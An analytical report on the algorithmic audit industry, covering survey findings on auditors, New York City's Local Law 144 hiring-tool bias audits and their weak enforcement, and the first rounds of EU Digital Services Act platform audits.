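Auditing an algorithm required no licence, unlike signing off a public company's accounts. To find out who was doing this work, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) catalogued and surveyed 438 people and 189 organisations with some connection to AI audits. Of the 152 who replied, only 56 had taken part in an audit.

Just 7% of the auditors surveyed followed a standard framework with a standard set of tools. Of the 43 asked for a link to their audit process, only seven sent documentation and four sent results, and several cited client confidentiality. The auditors also had little power over their clients. About 80% had recommended changes that the system's owner did not make, and 65% had no commitment from the owner to fix problems within a set time.

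Two audits of hiring software show how companies could use the label "audit". HireVue hired ORCAA, the auditing firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. O'Neil told researchers that clients wouldn't hire her if she demanded disclosure. Another company, pymetrics, paid academics to audit its software and published the full method and results. But it marketed the study as a "third-party audit", which normally means the auditor has no contract with the company, and several pymetrics employees co-wrote the study.

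O'Sullivan, who was running Parity by then, feared that a law requiring audits would attract "a whole rush of disingenuous businesses". She had a commercial reason to dislike cheap competitors, but she was also predicting a problem in her own industry. O'Neil, by contrast, feared that lawmakers would define an audit too narrowly. The people surveyed split almost evenly on whether the law should define audits or only provide standards and guidance.

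Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations. Governments should require companies that own or use AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards. They should also make companies tell people when an algorithm is involved in a decision about them, and disclose the main findings of audits. Auditors should take account of harm that people have reported and involve the groups most at risk. Governments or professional bodies should evaluate auditors and consider accrediting them. In the survey, 95% of respondents supported mandatory audits and 82% supported mandatory disclosure. Some respondents would profit from the audits, though most had never done one.

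Accreditation was much less popular, with about half of respondents ranking it last among 13 regulatory options. The researchers acknowledge that it could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups. These risks are the best reply to the complaint about unlicensed auditors. ProPublica, a news organisation, needed no credential to show that a criminal risk score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Respondents asked to name the best auditors tended to choose people who published their work. Publication lets other experts find mistakes, which a licence does not. But a second-party auditor, meaning a paid contractor, can publish only if the client agrees or the law requires it.

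In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board. They argue that fixed standards go out of date too quickly, citing ChatGPT, which changed its underlying model and gained image features in less than a year. They also think industry-written standards lack credibility. The board would keep revising the standards with input from developers, auditors, governments and the public. Its auditors would examine how a company chose its data, made design decisions and treated safety, as well as the finished model.

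Manheim and colleagues borrow this approach from aviation, nuclear power, accounting and medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, regularly inspects drug makers and publishes the results. Manheim and colleagues also warn that drug companies have sometimes captured their regulators. A board would improve the rules, but auditors would still depend on their clients unless the board also changed who chooses and pays the auditors. Accounting has had standards boards for decades, and companies still pay their own auditors.

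### Sellers as advisers

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes how a wave of policy activity on AI created business opportunities, including a fast-growing audit industry. Some people in that business also advised on policy. Navrina Singh, for example, sat on US, OECD and UN advisory bodies while running Credo AI.

This matters even if everyone acts in good faith. A founder who spends every day helping companies document their systems may come to see documentation as the answer, and will know less about problems her customers never bring to her. If governments hear mainly from such people, they may write rules that suit software.

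However, governments had few people to ask for advice. The catalogue was meant to cover the whole field, and it listed only 438 people, including researchers, campaigners and regulators as well as auditors. Many of those with practical experience worked for a vendor or for a large technology company with its own interests in the rules. Singh's seats and her job were public, so anyone reading the advice could take both into account.

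Vendors' influence also had limits. In 2024 Credo AI named four measures as sources of demand, and governments have since revoked, repealed or postponed three of them. To show more than a conflict of interest, critics would need an example of a vendor's advice changing a rule in a way that left the public worse off.

### Paperwork and its purpose

Research on privacy law offers a theory of how this could happen without anyone intending it. The legal scholar Ari Waldman built on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's studies of how employers responded to discrimination law. The theory, called legal endogeneity, holds that law can grow out of the practices of the organisations it is meant to regulate. It includes the idea of symbolic compliance, in which paperwork comes to stand in for the law's goal. Ahlawat and colleagues summarise the theory and apply it to AI.

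The process begins with a law that sets a vague duty or requires a procedure without specifying the result. A company's lawyers, consultants and compliance staff then decide what the duty means in practice, and set up policies, forms and reviews. Judges and regulators at first only mention these arrangements, later treat them as evidence that the company has complied, and eventually accept them as compliance. By then a company can satisfy the law with good paperwork while protecting people no better than before. The EU's data protection law, for example, lets companies process personal data for their "legitimate interests" but says little about what those are, so the companies' staff get the first chance to define them.

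The EU AI Act gives companies similar discretion, since it sets no numerical threshold for bias and lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. A vendor could make the 0.8 limit from the earlier hiring example the default setting for every customer. If regulators came to expect that limit, the vendor's default would become the working definition of fairness in hiring. Colorado's original Act would have moved more directly towards this kind of official acceptance by letting companies cite the NIST framework in their defence.

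Defenders respond that compliance sets a minimum standard, which voluntary ethics had failed to do. In the survey of the audit field, 89% of respondents agreed that companies take no action on ethical AI unless they face public pressure. Several of the ethics workers Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off, either before the study or after their interviews. For the rest, legal duties were the strongest argument. One said that a single lawyer who called something "a requirement based on regulation" could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Some companies had set up whole teams to document models or make advertising fairer because of existing or expected laws.

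Ali and colleagues' interviewees also wanted regulation, especially with fines, though some feared uniform rules, such as requiring every platform to collect demographic data. They had mixed feelings about checklists, which might not fix anything by themselves but could bring in an expert who would ask harder questions. Many saw privacy and security reviews as a model to follow, though Waldman saw cause for alarm in the privacy field.

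The disagreement is partly about facts that researchers could check. The critics would be wrong about compliance if companies with a legal duty changed or withdrew more systems than similar companies without one, and treated applicants or borrowers more fairly as a result. The legal minimum would be worth very little if companies filed complete records and regulators accepted them, but error rates and selection rates stayed the same. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies track how often they approve an update even though a fairness metric has crossed its limit. A governance platform could produce that figure from its records. Outsiders can't see those records, but New York City and the EU require some companies to publish audit results.

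## What legally required audits showed

The industry's defenders and critics disagree about whether an audit that a company has bought measures the harm people are worried about, and whether an auditor will report bad news about a paying client. Two laws have now produced enough public audits to give partial answers. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software, and the EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms.

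### What New York asked for

New York City passed Local Law 144 in late 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. That is above US regulators' warning threshold of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the number, although other discrimination laws still apply.

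In this example, whose numbers are all invented, the employer also has 40 applicants whose sex it doesn't know. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45/140 and their ratio would fall to 0.64. If the tool selected all 40 instead, the rate would be 85/140 and the ratio 1.21, which would make women the favoured group. The auditor would still publish 0.9, because the calculation leaves out anyone of unknown sex.

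### Few audits to read

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits the way a job applicant might. In late 2023 the students checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The rest did not necessarily break the law. Some employers don't use such software, and others have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgment. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, so they can't tell whether an employer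 is breaking the law or is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When the team contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered.

Businesses had fought for this narrow definition. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues read the 46 public comments from the last round of rule-making and interviewed 17 experts and practitioners. Civil society groups, including some of the paper's authors, had wanted the city to drop the phrase "substantially assist", which is central to the definition, because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the phrase, and the city kept it. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

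Several auditors said, in interviews cited by Wright and colleagues, that some employers paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Their lawyers may have advised this, since the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a much larger discrimination claim. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

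The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look better than it is. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry told interviewers that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would score below 0.8.

### What the numbers left out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits themselves. The team, from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours searching for audits because the city keeps no public register. By November 2024 it had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job as a separate audit. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%.

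In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. That share is far higher than nine in 386, partly because a single report can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. A small group can also fall below 0.8 by chance. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Still, more than half of these audits included a ratio that could be relevant to a discrimination case, which counts against the idea that paid auditors never publish bad news.

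Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues repeated the calculation above wherever they had the figures. If all the missing applicants belonged to the group being tested, which the researchers admit is unlikely, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 in 70% of cases. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

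Many of the other gaps come from the law and the city's rules. Audits must cover race and sex but not age or disability. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the groups left out were often Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably posted results from the same underlying analyses of HireVue's tools, so a JetBlue applicant can't tell how much of the audit is about JetBlue.

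An audit that follows the rules can miss bias even when the data is complete. If a tool gives scores, the auditor must compare the share of each group that scores above the median, wherever the employer sets its cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and five women, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 0.33, and no one has to publish it. Cathy O'Neil had feared that lawmakers would define an audit too narrowly, and in New York they did.

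### What the auditors did

The auditors were responsible for other faults. The rules let them use "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a meaningful result, and 16% of the reports did so. Gerchick and colleagues found that some of this data consisted of applicant scores generated by a random-number function. Random scores will be roughly even between large groups however biased the tool is, so an audit based on them cannot show whether it is.

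One auditor announced that tools had "passed", even when it had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool. Wright and colleagues noticed that Holistic AI's audit of the property company Lendlease gave no impact ratios for race.

Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that people still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client with no data on gender made it up by assuming a 50/50 split, because the US population is split roughly that way. Another auditor said the city gave so little guidance on choosing data that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said they would never do this themselves.

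Even careful auditors could have trouble getting the data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but the software vendor often holds the records, and some vendors refused to release them or cited non-disclosure agreements. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some of the auditors' clients had never collected data on ethnicity or gender and argued that their tools therefore couldn't be biased.

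Local Law 144 requires that an auditor have no financial stake in the employer or the product, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Many of the interviewees audited companies they already worked with. Some also helped clients prepare for the audit or advised them on what to fix afterwards. Two interviewees pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent.

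One auditor defended close contact with clients, saying that better data practices at the client improved the audit. That may well be true, but two other interviewees said consulting paid better than auditing, which gives a firm that does both a reason to keep its clients happy. This doesn't prove that any auditor softened a result.

Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One called it "the first pancake", meaning a poor but necessary first attempt. Several said it had led clients to document their AI systems or think more broadly about responsible AI. The industry's defenders had predicted this effect, but the evidence again comes from people selling the service.

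### The city checks the audits

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the review in detail. The article appeared on the blog of DCI, which sells the audits the law requires.

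The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Cornell researchers and the ACLU had already identified these companies as having published audits, so they were employers that had at least tried to comply. One company could account for several of the potential violations, and nobody has proved any of them, so the count doesn't show that 17 companies broke the law.

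The department mostly waited for complaints, and few came. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer. When the department reviewed the 32 companies, it didn't use its workbook for investigating cases or consult the city's technology office, though both were available.

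In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Without complaints or inspections, it has little basis for saying that non-compliance isn't widespread. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to check bias audits more thoroughly, get technical help and track whether companies renewed their audits each year. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

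That may change, because the department now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protection, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

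### Europe's platform audits

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year and publish it. These audits are much broader than New York's, covering dozens of duties, from writing clear terms of use to assessing "systemic risks" such as disinformation. The auditor gives an opinion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who lacks the evidence to decide can decline to give one.

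Holistic AI had one of the best-known clients, Wikipedia, and completed its audit on 16 December 2024, according to its *Auditing Wikipedia Under the Digital Services Act*. The main fault it found was that Wikipedia's terms of use were not available in every official EU language, which affected eight countries, including Italy and Poland. Holistic AI also wanted the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, to stop relying on volunteers for translations and to write separate terms for the EU. Bri, HaeB and colleagues report in *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, that the foundation promised to make its terms less US-centric but apparently rejected a separate EU version.

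Large accounting firms did most of the other audits. Deloitte, EY and KPMG audited seven of the eight social media platforms in the first round, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. X used FTI Consulting. The consulting firms that offered audits under the European law were not doing New York's bias audits when Groves and colleagues did their interviews.

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann predicted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional auditors would standardise the field. The first round of audits under the Digital Services Act supports their prediction. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that 17 of the 19 reports, all except those on Wikipedia and X, followed ISAE 3000, a general standard that accountants use for work other than auditing accounts. Most auditors also used a template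 from the European Contact Group, which represents the largest accountancy networks.

Standard reports were not necessarily good. Holznagel complains that the auditors avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta, for instance, ruled out opinions on what the law meant, so EY copied out each legal duty and added Meta's definitions where Meta had them. Meta defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. That is useful for the public to know, but an auditor who accepts the client's definition is checking only whether the client met its own standard.

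EY also gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the European Commission was investigating the company, so the audit had gaps where regulators had doubts. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of the platform's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. These companies' recommendation algorithms determine what hundreds of millions of people see and are a large part of why the EU wanted audits.

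Holznagel's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (DSA Observatory, 2025) examined all 19 reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedure on systemic risks, confirming that a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a response. Only X received a negative opinion on these duties. Its auditor went ahead with the audit despite a European Commission investigation and reported seeing no evidence that X's risk assessments were "robust and effective". Holznagel considers this audit better than the others, but allows that X may have complied less than other platforms.

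The second round of audits only partly supports the prediction about standardisation. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 platforms and search engines. Most reports now had a table of opinions for every duty, which makes them easier to compare, but the auditors still tested in different ways and didn't always explain how. KPMG itself audits platforms under the Act, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the inconsistency.

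Auditors were willing to give bad marks to the companies that paid them. In the second round, 19 of the 23 received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% the year before. Companies most often failed to tell people promptly what had happened to content they reported and how they could challenge the decision. An auditor can check that against a log. It is much harder to check whether a recommendation algorithm harms its users, and a negative finding would cost the client far more.

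Wikipedia's results changed the most. It was the only platform with no negative opinions in the first round, and it had the highest share of them in the second. A stricter audit or worse compliance could explain the change. KPMG's method also exaggerates it, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG counted that opinion once for each duty in the article.

X, by contrast, received no negative opinion on any individual duty in the second round, and the auditor's overall opinion was negative only because of the Commission's investigations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. The fine may concern an earlier period than the audit, so it doesn't show that the auditor was wrong. Comparing auditors' opinions with regulators' findings would be a good test of whether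 paid auditors report bad news, but by KPMG's count the Commission had finished only three of its 15 investigations.
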